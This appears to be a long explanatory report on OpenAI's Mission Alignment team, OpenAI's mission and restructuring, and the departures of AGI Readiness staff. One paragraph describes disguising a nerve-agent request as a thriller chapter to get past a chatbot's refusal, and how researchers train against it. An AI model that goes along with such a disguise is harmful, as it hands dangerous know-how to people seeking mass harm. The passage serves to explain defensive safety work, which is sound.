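# OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, September 2024 to February 2026: its mandate and its work

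## OpenAI's mission and two meanings of "alignment"

Mission Alignment was a team at OpenAI led by the researcher Josh Achiam. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on 25 September 2024, and it had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Press reports of the disbanding disagreed about the team's purpose, probably partly because of its name. "Alignment" has two meanings at OpenAI, and people inside and outside the company had been arguing over its "mission" for some time.

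### The mission and the company

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do most paid jobs better than people and without constant supervision, but how it works internally doesn't matter. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". Achiam gave the charter's definition when an audience member asked him to define AGI at a company event in February 2026. He added that AGI "might not differ that much" from the systems of the time, according to the transcript published by OpenAI (2026).

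In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI undertook to try to build AGI, but said it would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else do so. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), which covered the charter that month, was not quite right to treat building AGI as the mission itself. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

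The mission describes an outcome for the world but leaves open most of what a company has to decide along the way, including what to release, when, and to whom. The charter's principles offer only limited guidance because they can conflict. OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it believed advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society, but it also wrote that it feared a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. Staying at the cutting edge usually means taking part in that race. Someone has to weigh the two commitments each time they conflict, and people who care equally about the mission can reach different conclusions.

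*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the wording of the mission in OpenAI's annual tax filings. The early filings gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, reduced the mission to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The word "safely" first appeared in the filing for 2022, according to the programmer Simon Willison, not in every earlier filing as Gioino reported, although the older versions did mention building "safe AI technology". The sentence in the 2024 filing came from OpenAI's charter, which was already more than six years old, and this weakens the case that OpenAI dropped safety from its purpose in 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, also made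 a narrower and stronger argument that it is harder to hold a board accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, mostly because of the cost of computing power (OpenAI, 2019). Its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, along with something like startup shares to attract staff. Their compromise was a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the charter came first, even at the expense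 of their own holdings.

On paper this is a strong arrangement. Its first hard test came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman, citing a breakdown in communication and a loss of trust. He returned five days later with overwhelming support from employees and investors. In September 2024, within a day of Altman's announcement of the Mission Alignment team, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) described a plan under which the nonprofit would keep a minority stake but lose control. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI would also try to remove the cap on investors' returns. A spokesperson replied that the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist", but did not address whether it would keep control.

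Some of the doubters had worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeffrey Wu, a lead author on the paper about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, left in July. Two months later he said that the nonprofit had "had its mission reinterpreted to be fully aligned with profit". Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes both, along with an older remark that is relevant to what a mission alignment team might be for. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had been uneasy about the for-profit company in 2019 but came to accept it, partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern. He wrote then that whether the organisation stayed true to its purpose was "ultimately" a matter of culture. Obsolete's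 reporting suggests that this assurance was fragile, since five years later most of the staff were new and OpenAI had lost the majority of its most safety-conscious employees.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground, so no court has ruled on whether he was right. The plan to end nonprofit control did not go through in the form Reuters had described, though the restructuring did remove the cap on returns. Under the structure announced in October 2025, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the new for-profit company's shares and appoints all of its directors. Gioino's claim that the nonprofit had given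 up "74% control" conflates ownership with the power to choose the board.

### Technical alignment and mission alignment

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including under attack or when the stakes are high. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on a research blog, describes the aim as systems that "consistently follow human intent in complex, real-world scenarios and adversarial conditions" and stay controllable. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the corresponding failure as an AI whose behaviour is out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent".

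A person who wants instructions for making a nerve agent, and knows that a chatbot will refuse a plain request, might ask instead for a thriller chapter in which a chemist talks an apprentice through each step. Researchers who want the model to refuse this collect many such requests, have people compare the model's replies, and train it to make replies that leave out the dangerous part more likely. They then test the model on disguises that were not in the training set and on harmless requests from people who really are writing thrillers, since a model that refuses everything to do with chemistry has also failed. Finally, they count how many attacks got through and how many innocent users got no help.

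Mission alignment means keeping a company's decisions and culture in line with its stated purpose. Suppose the company must decide whether to release a new model to everyone or only to people who pay $200 a month. The subscriptions would pay for computing power, which the company says it needs to build AGI. But its mission concerns all of humanity, and most people will not pay that much. Experiments on the model cannot settle this question. Someone involved in the decision has to ask who gains and who is left out, early enough to affect the outcome.

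Achiam has described doing something close to this. At the February 2026 event, he said that OpenAI constantly faces complicated questions about how its technology will appear in the world, and that he liked to join those conversations and "advocate for something that's in the public interest". He was describing a good week in his next job, as chief futurist, so the remark is decent evidence of how he saw his place in the company but weaker evidence of what the team had done.

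A company can succeed at one kind of alignment and fail at the other. Its models could follow instructions perfectly even though it has abandoned its mission, or its staff could sincerely believe in the mission and still release a model they do not know how to control. Technical alignment requires machine-learning experiments and a great deal of computing power, while mission alignment depends more on access to senior people and a willingness to challenge them.

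The two meanings do overlap, though, which makes the naming problem worse. To train a model to respect human values, somebody has to say which values, and whose. In the thriller example, deciding when a convincing scene becomes a usable recipe means judging how much risk is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement. Achiam's picture of safety connects the two kinds of work, with people first discussing which outcomes they can accept, the discussion gradually turning into specifications, and engineers then building technology to meet them. A team working on the first stage could spend all its time discussing safety without training any models.

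OpenAI has used "alignment" in both senses for years, sometimes within a single document. In the 2019 announcement of the for-profit company, OpenAI wrote that its safety staff's job was to make sure AI systems are "aligned with human values", and that it was lucky to have "mission-aligned" investors. The charter applies the word to projects and areas of work, never to models. Wu extended it to the mission's relation to profit. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote of "technical alignment" in one paragraph and of "alignment" problems, with no adjective, in the next.

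Among people who work on AI safety, "alignment" on its own nearly always means technical alignment, and readers of a news story about AI safety are likely to understand "head of mission alignment" that way. OpenAI had a separate Alignment team, which did work on models. *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, written by a member of that team, presents the blog as a place for safety research too short or informal for the company's main site. The two teams' names are easy to confuse. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Achiam had left the company and listed him as "former head of mission alignment" in a passage about departures from OpenAI's "safety and alignment teams". That description may be fair given his earlier career, but it doesn't follow from his job title alone.

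### Josh Achiam before September 2024

Achiam studied physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida because he hoped to work towards faster-than-light travel. He then decided that artificial intelligence might be a quicker way to solve problems of that size. He earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. By his own account, he joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017. Piedmont Exedra reported that when he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026, he said he started in September 2017 and became a full-time employee that December. He became a research scientist working on safety and also worked on teaching materials, including a course called Spinning Up in Deep RL.

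The best-known story about Achiam's early years at OpenAI comes from the same testimony. In 2018 Musk told a meeting of nearly the whole staff, some 50 or 60 people, that he was leaving the board and wanted to pursue AGI separately to reach it faster. Achiam told him that a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

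Achiam gave this account as a witness for OpenAI, and he also told the jury that the company was irretrievably dedicated to its mission. Under cross-examination he agreed that he had held OpenAI equity worth more than $10 million. That is a reason to give less weight to his verdict on the company, though not to disbelieve the story about the trophy.

Achiam said in February 2026 that he had started on the technical side and gradually came to think that some questions about safety have no algorithmic answer and depend on "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk". In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he summarizes his career as two posts, research scientist in AI safety and then Head of Mission Alignment. Taken at face value, this is a move from the technical sense of alignment towards the other one. But he gave this account in retrospect, while introducing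 himself in a new job that called for that breadth, and people tend to describe their careers as more orderly than they were.

### The kinds of evidence

There is little public information about the team. It consists of Altman's announcement, a farewell message from Brundage that mentions the team, Achiam's descriptions of his work, some published writing, the press reports of February 2026, and what happened to the people and their work afterwards.

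These sources differ in what they can support. An announcement is good evidence of what a company intended, or wanted people to think it intended, but poor evidence of what happened over the next sixteen months. Brundage was leaving OpenAI and had little reason to promote a new team, but he wrote when it was about a month old. Achiam knows more about the team than anyone else who has spoken publicly, but he also has the most at stake in how its work is seen. According to OpenAI's official biography of him, his job as head of the team was to support the organisation in "defining and evangelizing the mission", which does not sound like laboratory work. Published writing can be checked, but a team whose job was partly to argue with colleagues would have done much of its work in meetings and internal messages. None of these sources records what advice the team gave or whether anyone at OpenAI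 took it.

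## How OpenAI set up the team, and the projects it inherited

### Altman's note to staff

Altman announced Achiam's appointment in a note to staff that was mostly about departures. On the morning of Wednesday 25 September 2024, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Altman that she was resigning after six and a half years. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who led the work on post-training, announced their departures the same day. Post-training is the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into something that can hold a conversation and follow instructions. Altman wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", and that Murati's timing had made it sensible to announce everything together. O'Brien (2024) reported in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* that he shared the note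 on social media later that day.

Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces the full text of Altman's message. Altman described Achiam's new job, Head of Mission Alignment, in one sentence. Achiam would be "working across the company" to see that OpenAI got "all pieces (and culture) right", so that it would be "in a place to succeed at the mission". Altman added that Achiam would report directly to him, as would the two heads of research, the two heads of the Applied team (which turned research into products), and the chief information security officer.

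Altman's note announced a job and didn't mention a team. Four weeks later, Brundage was still writing of a team that Achiam "is building". Achiam got the job first and seems to have recruited the team afterward. In 2026, Platformer described the note as naming the leader of a new team, which is reasonable in hindsight.

The job was also new, so Achiam had no predecessor whose duties could show what Altman had in mind. The phrase "working across the company" gives the job a very wide scope but gives little indication of its authority. By contrast, Altman wrote that Mark Chen, the new senior vice president of research, "will now lead the research org". A head of research can assign people to projects and remove them, while someone who works across departments usually has to persuade the people who run them.

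Reporting to Altman would have helped with that, because the heads of research and of the Applied team also reported to him. If Achiam thought the company was about to release a product in a way that went against the mission, he could raise it with the product's managers and, if they disagreed, with Altman. But Altman gave him no right to delay the release and mentioned no separate line to the board. If Altman had made the decision himself, Achiam would have had to ask him to reconsider it.

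In the same note, Altman wrote that he had spent most of the past year or so on the non-technical parts of OpenAI and was looking forward to spending most of his time on the technical and product parts. Achiam thus got direct access to Altman just as Altman was turning away from non-technical work, which includes culture. But that may be why Altman wanted somebody to look after culture.

"All pieces" is vague, and culture is the only piece Altman named. He put it in brackets, which might mark an afterthought or a reminder of something people tend to forget. Brundage gave a good reason for taking it seriously in his October post: culture matters especially at companies building the most advanced AI because regulation does not determine much of their decision-making, which is "rather up to the people at the company". If an engineer finds a problem two days before a launch and no law requires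 anyone to report it, whether it gets reported may depend largely on whether engineers there normally speak up. But culture is difficult to measure, and Altman set no standard for judging whether Achiam had got it right.

The last phrase gives Achiam the fairly modest task of preparing OpenAI to be in a position to succeed.

In his note, Altman gave no staff number, budget or deadline, and he assigned Achiam no research agenda or authority over releases. He did not use the word "safety" or discuss how models should behave.

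Some of these omissions mean little. Altman gave no budget for Chen either, but Chen was taking over a department that everyone at OpenAI already knew. Achiam's post was new, so the missing details leave much more unclear. Altman was writing in a hurry, and he promised to answer questions at a meeting of the whole staff the next day, so employees may have heard more about the job than he wrote down. He described Chen's promotion as part of a long-term succession plan and said the security appointment had been planned "for quite some time". He wrote nothing similar about Achiam, so it is unclear whether he had been considering the post for months or settled it that day.

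Altman's note suggests that the "alignment" in Achiam's title referred to the company rather than to technical research. The note refers to culture and the mission, and Altman placed Achiam outside the research organisation under Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which was the obvious place to run technical alignment research. Given his background, Achiam could still have done some technical work from anywhere in the organisation, but Altman did not ask for any in his note.

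Few people outside OpenAI had reason to care about this at the time. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* covered the promotions of Chen and Pachocki without mentioning Achiam. Business Today (2024) listed him among "other key appointments".

Altman's launch statement is good evidence of how he wanted staff to understand the job on 25 September 2024, but not of much else, including what the job later involved. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI had Achiam and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explain to members of the OpenAI Forum what the company's restructuring meant. That duty is compatible with Altman's statement, but nobody could have predicted it from the statement.

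### The AGI Readiness team

On 23 October 2024, four weeks after Altman's note, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI and that his team, AGI Readiness, would not continue. His *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* is the main source for what AGI Readiness did and the only detailed one for its connection with Mission Alignment.

Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a policy researcher, then as head of the Policy Research team, and finally as senior adviser for AGI Readiness. He credited the two teams he had led with a substantial influence on how OpenAI released its models. They started its external red-teaming programme, in which outside experts try to make a model do harmful things so that OpenAI can fix the problems they find. They also led work on the first several "system cards", which describe a model's risks and the tests OpenAI has run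 on it. They published research on the social effects of language models, the regulation of advanced AI, and compute governance, the use of control over computer chips as a tool of AI policy. Brundage listed all this work together, so it is hard to tell how much AGI Readiness did and how much the older Policy Research team did.

He wrote that in his last job he had begun to think more explicitly about "two kinds of AGI readiness": OpenAI's ability to "steward" increasingly powerful systems, and the world's ability to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors.

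If OpenAI trained a model that was much better than earlier ones at finding security flaws in software, the company's readiness would depend on whether it had tested for that ability, whether it could stop thieves from copying the model, and whether its managers would really hold back a profitable product. The world's readiness would depend on other people, such as officials who would need to understand what the model could do and businesses that would need to repair their software. A company could handle its own part well and still release the model into a world that couldn't cope with it. To improve the world's readiness, Brundage wanted Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the government bureau responsible for tracking advanced chips after export.

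Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other "frontier lab", meaning a company working on the most advanced AI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. News reports quoted this widely, usually without the next sentence, in which he said he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. Being on track, he wrote, would depend on factors including how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how hard safety turned out to be.

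Journalists had trouble describing AGI Readiness, as they later would with Mission Alignment. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, a republished CNBC story, used "safety team" in its headline but said the team advised on how prepared the company and the world were. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* called it a group "responsible for developing safeguards", which makes it sound like an engineering team. heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* came closer by describing a team that advised the company. Brundage wrote that his advice was for OpenAI's executives and board. Still, "adviser" understates the earlier work on red teaming and system cards, which changed what OpenAI did before it released a model.

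Brundage said he was leaving because he wanted more time and freedom to publish, thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working for it, and had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about the gaps he saw. None of this would have prevented OpenAI from appointing a new leader, and he did not explain why the team had to close. According to heise online, OpenAI gave no reason for dissolving it. The statement its spokesperson gave CNBC praised Brundage and his plans for independent research.

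### Where the projects went

The clearest transfer was the Economic Research team, which studied how AI affects jobs and growth. The team, led by Pamela Mishkin, had until recently been part of AGI Readiness. It moved to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, rather than to Mission Alignment.

OpenAI would spread the rest of the staff across other teams. Brundage did not specify how (Fortune, 2024). He then wrote that he was working closely with Achiam on the "transfer of some projects" to the Mission Alignment team.

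Brundage's claim that a transfer was under way seems solid. He also made it, in nearly the same words, in his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete transcribed from screenshots he had posted. He tagged Achiam in the message. Achiam and the members of AGI Readiness would have known if the claim was false, and Brundage had nothing obvious to gain from inventing it.

Brundage did not name the projects, and OpenAI's statement to CNBC did not mention them, so the evidence from autumn 2024 does not show which ones passed from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment. The handover may not have been completed. Brundage published his post on a Wednesday and his last day was that Friday, which left him little time to oversee it after the announcement, although he and Achiam may have started earlier.

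The best candidate for an inherited project is a paper on "levels of AI", a framework Brundage's team had been working on that would describe progress in steps. Brundage thought the term AGI encouraged people to think of a single line that AI either has or hasn't crossed. He hoped that "OpenAI and I" would publish something about the framework before long. Someone at OpenAI would presumably have had to continue the company's share of that work, and Achiam's team is a plausible choice. But Brundage mentioned the paper and the transfer in different parts of the post and did not connect them.

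The team is less likely to have inherited the red-teaming programme or the system cards. Brundage wrote that his teams had started the programme and driven the "first several" system cards, which suggests that other people were responsible for both by 2024. Achiam may have taken over some of Brundage's work advising executives and the board, since he had a direct line to Altman. But this was Brundage's personal role as much as a project, and Brundage did not say that anyone would succeed him in it.

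The projects the team inherited may have concerned OpenAI's own readiness, since most of the rest seems to have gone elsewhere. Economics went to Chatterji. Much of the work on the world's readiness was leaving with Brundage, who listed six subjects he hoped to study outside the company, including regulation, compute governance and forecasting AI progress, and noted that he had published on all six before and during his time at OpenAI. Work on OpenAI's own readiness would also resemble the task Altman had given Achiam of getting the company into a position to succeed. But Brundage never divided the work this way, and "some projects" could just as well have meant something smaller, such as a few unfinished papers.

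Brundage also had reasons to be tactful. He thanked Altman and Kwon, among many others, for comments on earlier versions of his post. OpenAI had offered his next venture funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and this support would not give it the right to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept, partly because he worried about his independence. Obsolete suggested another possible motive. Harsh criticism from a departing employee who worries about safety may deter people with the same worries from joining the company, which would be bad if staff can still influence its decisions.

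These motives are more relevant to what Brundage may have left out than to the facts he reported. Obsolete also quoted an anonymous commenter who concluded that Brundage must have seen that executives weren't listening, since he would surely have more advice to give in future. That is possible, but Brundage gave a simpler explanation when he said he expected to achieve more from outside. Tact might also have led him to make a small handover of projects sound more substantial than it was. It is kind to tell members of a team being broken up that some of their projects will continue, and it can be true even if most of the work stops.

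### Rosie Campbell's account

Rosie Campbell's account is a useful check on Brundage's because she worked closely with him and stayed a little longer. She joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. She later moved to Policy Research. Her work included tests for dangerous abilities in models, the governance of AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and the question of whether AI systems might one day be sentient.

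She left in late 2024. In a farewell message to colleagues, she wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of AGI Readiness, she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively elsewhere. She could not see a place at the company to continue the kind of work she had been doing, though she was grateful that OpenAI had supported such unusual research. She also reminded them that the mission was about more than building AGI, and that a lot remained to be done to make sure it benefited humanity.

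The Mission Alignment team seems like a natural place for someone with Campbell's views. It had existed, at least in name, for about two months, and Achiam was supposed to be taking on projects from her group. Campbell didn't mention the team. Most likely, the transfer was narrow and didn't cover her subjects. But Achiam may also have had no vacancy, or Campbell may have wanted to leave anyway, since she also wrote that changes at OpenAI over the previous year had unsettled her.

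Campbell gave a second account on 7 May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony. She said the AGI Readiness team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It was particularly concerned about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI's abilities. OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission "without that kind of work being done".

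Campbell said that about half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial. Brundage had not given an estimate, and his description of a team distributed among other teams now looks incomplete, though he was writing before most of his colleagues had to choose. Any of those who stayed could have brought projects to Achiam or joined him, but Campbell's reported testimony did not cover where they went.

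Campbell's testimony warrants caution. Musk's side chose her because her story helped its case that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. She was also describing events from eighteen months earlier, and some of the dates are wrong. According to the court report, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both AGI Readiness and the Superalignment team, but Superalignment had closed in May and Brundage had announced the end of AGI Readiness in October. The mistake could be hers or the reporter's.

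Her testimony agrees on the main point with what she wrote when she left. She also made statements that did not help Musk, which suggests that she was not simply trying to damage OpenAI. She said that his AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She also acknowledged signing the letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023, because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

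OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell about the company's need for computing power. She accepted that commercial products needed a lot of it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This is a disagreement about what OpenAI is for. If the company has to build AGI itself, it needs the computers and probably also the products that pay for them. If it can fulfil its mission by helping others handle AGI well, as its charter allows, then research like Campbell's is more central to its work. Whether she is right about how much OpenAI lost when the team closed depends partly on which of these one accepts, but her report that she could find no place for her work doesn't depend on either.

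In The Verge's live trial notes (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Elizabeth Lopatto asked why Campbell was there, since she had been neither an executive nor a board member and had not witnessed any decisions about Musk's donations. That is a fair objection to her value in the lawsuit, but it matters much less here because she had been a member of AGI Readiness and knew first-hand what OpenAI offered her when the team closed. Lopatto also found it hard to take preparation for AGI seriously because she thought AGI was impossible, which is a reason to doubt that the work was worth doing but has no bearing on whether it continued. The jury never had to decide how far to believe Campbell on this, because OpenAI won on the statute of limitations, as The American Lawyer (2026) noted in an interview with OpenAI's trial lawyers.

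Brundage's and Campbell's accounts can both be true. Achiam could have taken over a few projects while research on agents, sentience or concentrations of power ended or moved somewhere Campbell couldn't see. But both had left OpenAI by the end of 2024, more than a year before Mission Alignment ended, so neither was there to see what Achiam did with the projects he received.

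## What Josh Achiam says he worked on, and what was published

### Achiam's account of the job

Achiam gave his fullest account of his work as head of mission alignment after he had left that role. It was only a few sentences long and came during a half-hour event at the OpenAI Forum, the company's discussion programme for outside experts and enthusiasts. OpenAI posted the event on 26 February 2026, when he had been chief futurist for less than a month. He said that as head he had thought about how the technology could help fulfil the mission, and had focused on three topics: how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could make better use of AI to help people, and "novel classes of risks" that go beyond present-day safety frameworks.

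A safety framework here is a company's written plan for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The company chooses a set of dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, tests each new model for those abilities, and adds safeguards based on the results. This works for dangers that a test of a single model can reveal. But two countries might come close to war because each feared that the other was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, even if every model involved had passed its tests.

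Achiam gave no example of a novel risk in February. At another Forum event in April, about two months after the team closed, he called biological threats to the food supply chain a "hobby horse" of his and said they got too little attention, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). The interest may date from his earlier job, but he did not say so.

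None of Achiam's three topics is technical alignment, since a person could work on all of them without training a model. They also don't closely match Altman's launch statement. Altman asked Achiam to get "all pieces" right and named only culture, but his topics mostly concern the world outside OpenAI. Achiam was introducing a new, outward-facing job to outsiders, so he had reasons to leave out internal work. Still, his account doesn't support the idea that he spent most of his time on culture, and it weakens the guess that the projects he took over from AGI Readiness mainly concerned OpenAI's own preparedness.

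Achiam said "I" throughout this passage and didn't mention a team. A small team usually works on what its leader cares about, but some members of this one could have been working on something quite different.

OpenAI's official biography of Achiam, with its phrase about "defining and evangelizing the mission", accompanied the February event. The same text had appeared with an event in October 2025, when he was still head of mission alignment, and it was still in use in April 2026. So OpenAI did not write it to suit his new job or to answer press reports about the team's closure, and it is probably the best short statement of his official duties. "Evangelizing" presumably means persuading people to believe in the mission. OpenAI had settled the mission's wording in 2018, so "defining" is harder to interpret, but it could mean working out what counts as a benefit and how to share it, which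 the wording leaves open.

### Why he moved away from technical safety research

Achiam writes on his website that in his technical career he worked mostly on "safe exploration" in reinforcement learning (Achiam, in *About Me*). A system that learns by trial and error may do harm as it learns. One common approach gives the system a reward *R* for doing the task and a cost *C* for doing damage, and looks for the behaviour that maximises *R* while keeping *C* at or below some limit *d*. A warehouse robot might earn reward for every box it moves and incur a cost whenever it bumps into somebody. A good algorithm will find the fastest way to move boxes while keeping collisions within the limit, but it can't work out what the limit should be.

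Achiam did not use this example at the Forum, but it fits his view that people have to agree on acceptable outcomes before engineers can design for them. He said safety applied to "the entire social system" around a technology as well as the technology itself. Researchers cannot learn how many collisions people should accept by improving the robot's algorithm.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, since no experiment can produce *d*. But the people negotiating also need to know what is technically possible. If no existing method can keep the robot below five collisions a year, an agreement on two is worth little, except perhaps as a reason not to use the robot. Achiam also spoke of specifications "that everyone agrees on", but societies rarely reach that kind of agreement. They set speed limits and approve medicines while many people still object. Someone therefore needs the authority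 to decide, and an AI company is an awkward choice because it profits from the product.

His reasoning supports doing social work alongside technical research, and he never suggested giving up the research. At the October 2025 event (transcript in OpenAI, 2025), he said researchers on the company's safety teams had told him they wished they could run more experiments. He added that "they are working miracles". He was head of mission alignment at the time, and his use of "they" suggests that he didn't count his own team among the safety teams, though a pronoun in a live conversation is weak evidence.

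### Work with philanthropies, faculty and charities

The table lists the public work from when the team existed, or just after, that might be the team's. "Stated" means somebody at OpenAI attributed the work to the team. "Likely" means the circumstances suggest the work was the team's.

| Date | Work | Who presented or signed it | Link to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Thread on X about how AI will unsettle society | Achiam | Unknown |
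| By October 2025 | Collaboration with philanthropists and a meeting with faculty | An OpenAI colleague described it | Stated |
| By October 2025 | The "1,000 Nonprofit Jam" | OpenAI | Likely |
| October 2025 | Talk at The Curve | Achiam | Unknown |
| October 2025 | Forum event on OpenAI's restructuring | Achiam and Jason Kwon | Unknown |
| February 2026 | Paper on AI and international security | Four OpenAI employees, including Achiam | Likely |

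The one "stated" entry depends on remarks by Natalie Cone, who ran the Forum's community and hosted Achiam and Kwon at the October event. She told Achiam that he had "a really awesome team", which had been collaborating with philanthropists and had recently held "a sort of jam or convening" with faculty members. She was grateful that he had involved Forum members, and told the audience that "Josh's team leads a lot of this work". This seems to be the only public statement that a colleague made, while the team existed, about its activities rather than Achiam's own.

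Cone was hosting a promotional event, so her praise is weak evidence. Her factual claims are better evidence, because she had no obvious reason to invent a meeting with faculty, and some of the people listening might have attended it. By "this work" she probably meant the work with philanthropists and faculty that she had mentioned first, but she could also have meant the evaluations of OpenAI's models, for which she had just thanked Forum members. If Achiam's team led those evaluations as well, they would be closer to technical safety work than anything else in the table.

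Achiam described some of the work with charities at the same event. OpenAI was deciding how its new Foundation, which held shares worth about $130 billion, should spend its money. It had consulted a commission on the nonprofit's future, talked to large philanthropies about where AI could do the most good, and run the Nonprofit Jam in many cities across the country. At the jam Achiam had heard from educators who made teaching materials with AI and from charities that hoped to do more with very few staff. He also remembered somebody using AI to research overfishing in a place that depended on fishing for income, though he warned that his memory was "a little fuzzy".

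When he talked about the jam, he said "we", which in context meant OpenAI. The event fits his interest in helping philanthropies use AI, and he knew what participants had said, so his team was probably connected to it, although staff elsewhere in the company could have organised it.

Most of the October event was about the restructuring, and Achiam was plainly evangelizing when he argued that the new arrangement preserved "mission alignment" because the nonprofit still governed the company. He also pointed to the board's safety and security committee, which can consider only the mission when it decides what OpenAI may release. Kwon added that because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, its members legally owe their duty to the mission and don't have to weigh it against investors' interests. In this discussion, "mission alignment" clearly referred to the rules that govern a company, not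 to how a model behaves.

Achiam called the old structure "creakier than any of us had anticipated" and said critics' most common mistake was thinking that OpenAI's staff were insincere. A rule lets directors put the mission first, but he gave no example of the committee stopping or delaying a product, which would have been more persuasive evidence that they will do so than an assurance of sincerity.

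### The talk at The Curve

Achiam made his most personal public statement of the period in a talk at The Curve, a conference held in early October 2025. The attendees included policymakers, labour advocates, writers, economists and people from AI companies, and Golden Gate Institute's *Past editions* lists Achiam among them as Head of Mission Alignment. The talk grew out of a thread he posted in January 2025, about four months into the job, which he reproduces on his website (Achiam, in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*).

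He argued that AI would upset many "seemingly-robust equilibria", meaning arrangements that last because everyone involved has adapted to them. His list included domestic and international politics, efficient markets, the pace of technological change, and people's emotional dependence on each other. Accountancy is a simple example, though not one of his. Firms pay accountants well because the work takes years to learn, students take accountancy courses because the job pays well, and governments write tax rules on the assumption that businesses can hire someone who understands them. If a cheap AI system could do the work, they would all have to adjust at about the same time.

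He expected the prices of goods and labour to change first. Businesses, institutions and countries would then have to change their strategies, and finally people would have to rethink their purpose "if everything we care about is automatable". He thought the changes would begin in the 2020s and continue for most of the century, and that they could turn out wonderfully or go badly wrong.

Economists can at least check the first step, but the thread contains no figures, and Achiam did not say how large a change in prices would confirm it. He was mainly complaining that too few people took the subject seriously. The summary of the talk calls for "new scholarship and imagination", which fairly describes what he wanted from his audience.

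The talk shows what the team's leader was thinking about, but its link to the team is unknown. Achiam gave it under his job title and published it as his own work. When he announced his new post, he directed readers to the recording for his views on how AI would change the world, so he evidently saw the new job as continuing the old one in this respect. His long interview with Theo Jaffee, *Did We Already Reach AGI?* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), appeared in August 2026, six months after the team closed, so it can't count as the team's work.

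### The international security paper

The most substantial publication is *AI and International Security*, a research paper by Pruet, Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Achiam dated 6 February 2026. It draws on the literature and on conversations with 18 experts, including retired generals, former White House officials and senior managers at weapons laboratories. They wrote that large AI companies had concentrated on "the challenges of alignment, safety, and broad access" and set out to study relations between nations instead, so they did not see their subject as alignment in the technical sense.

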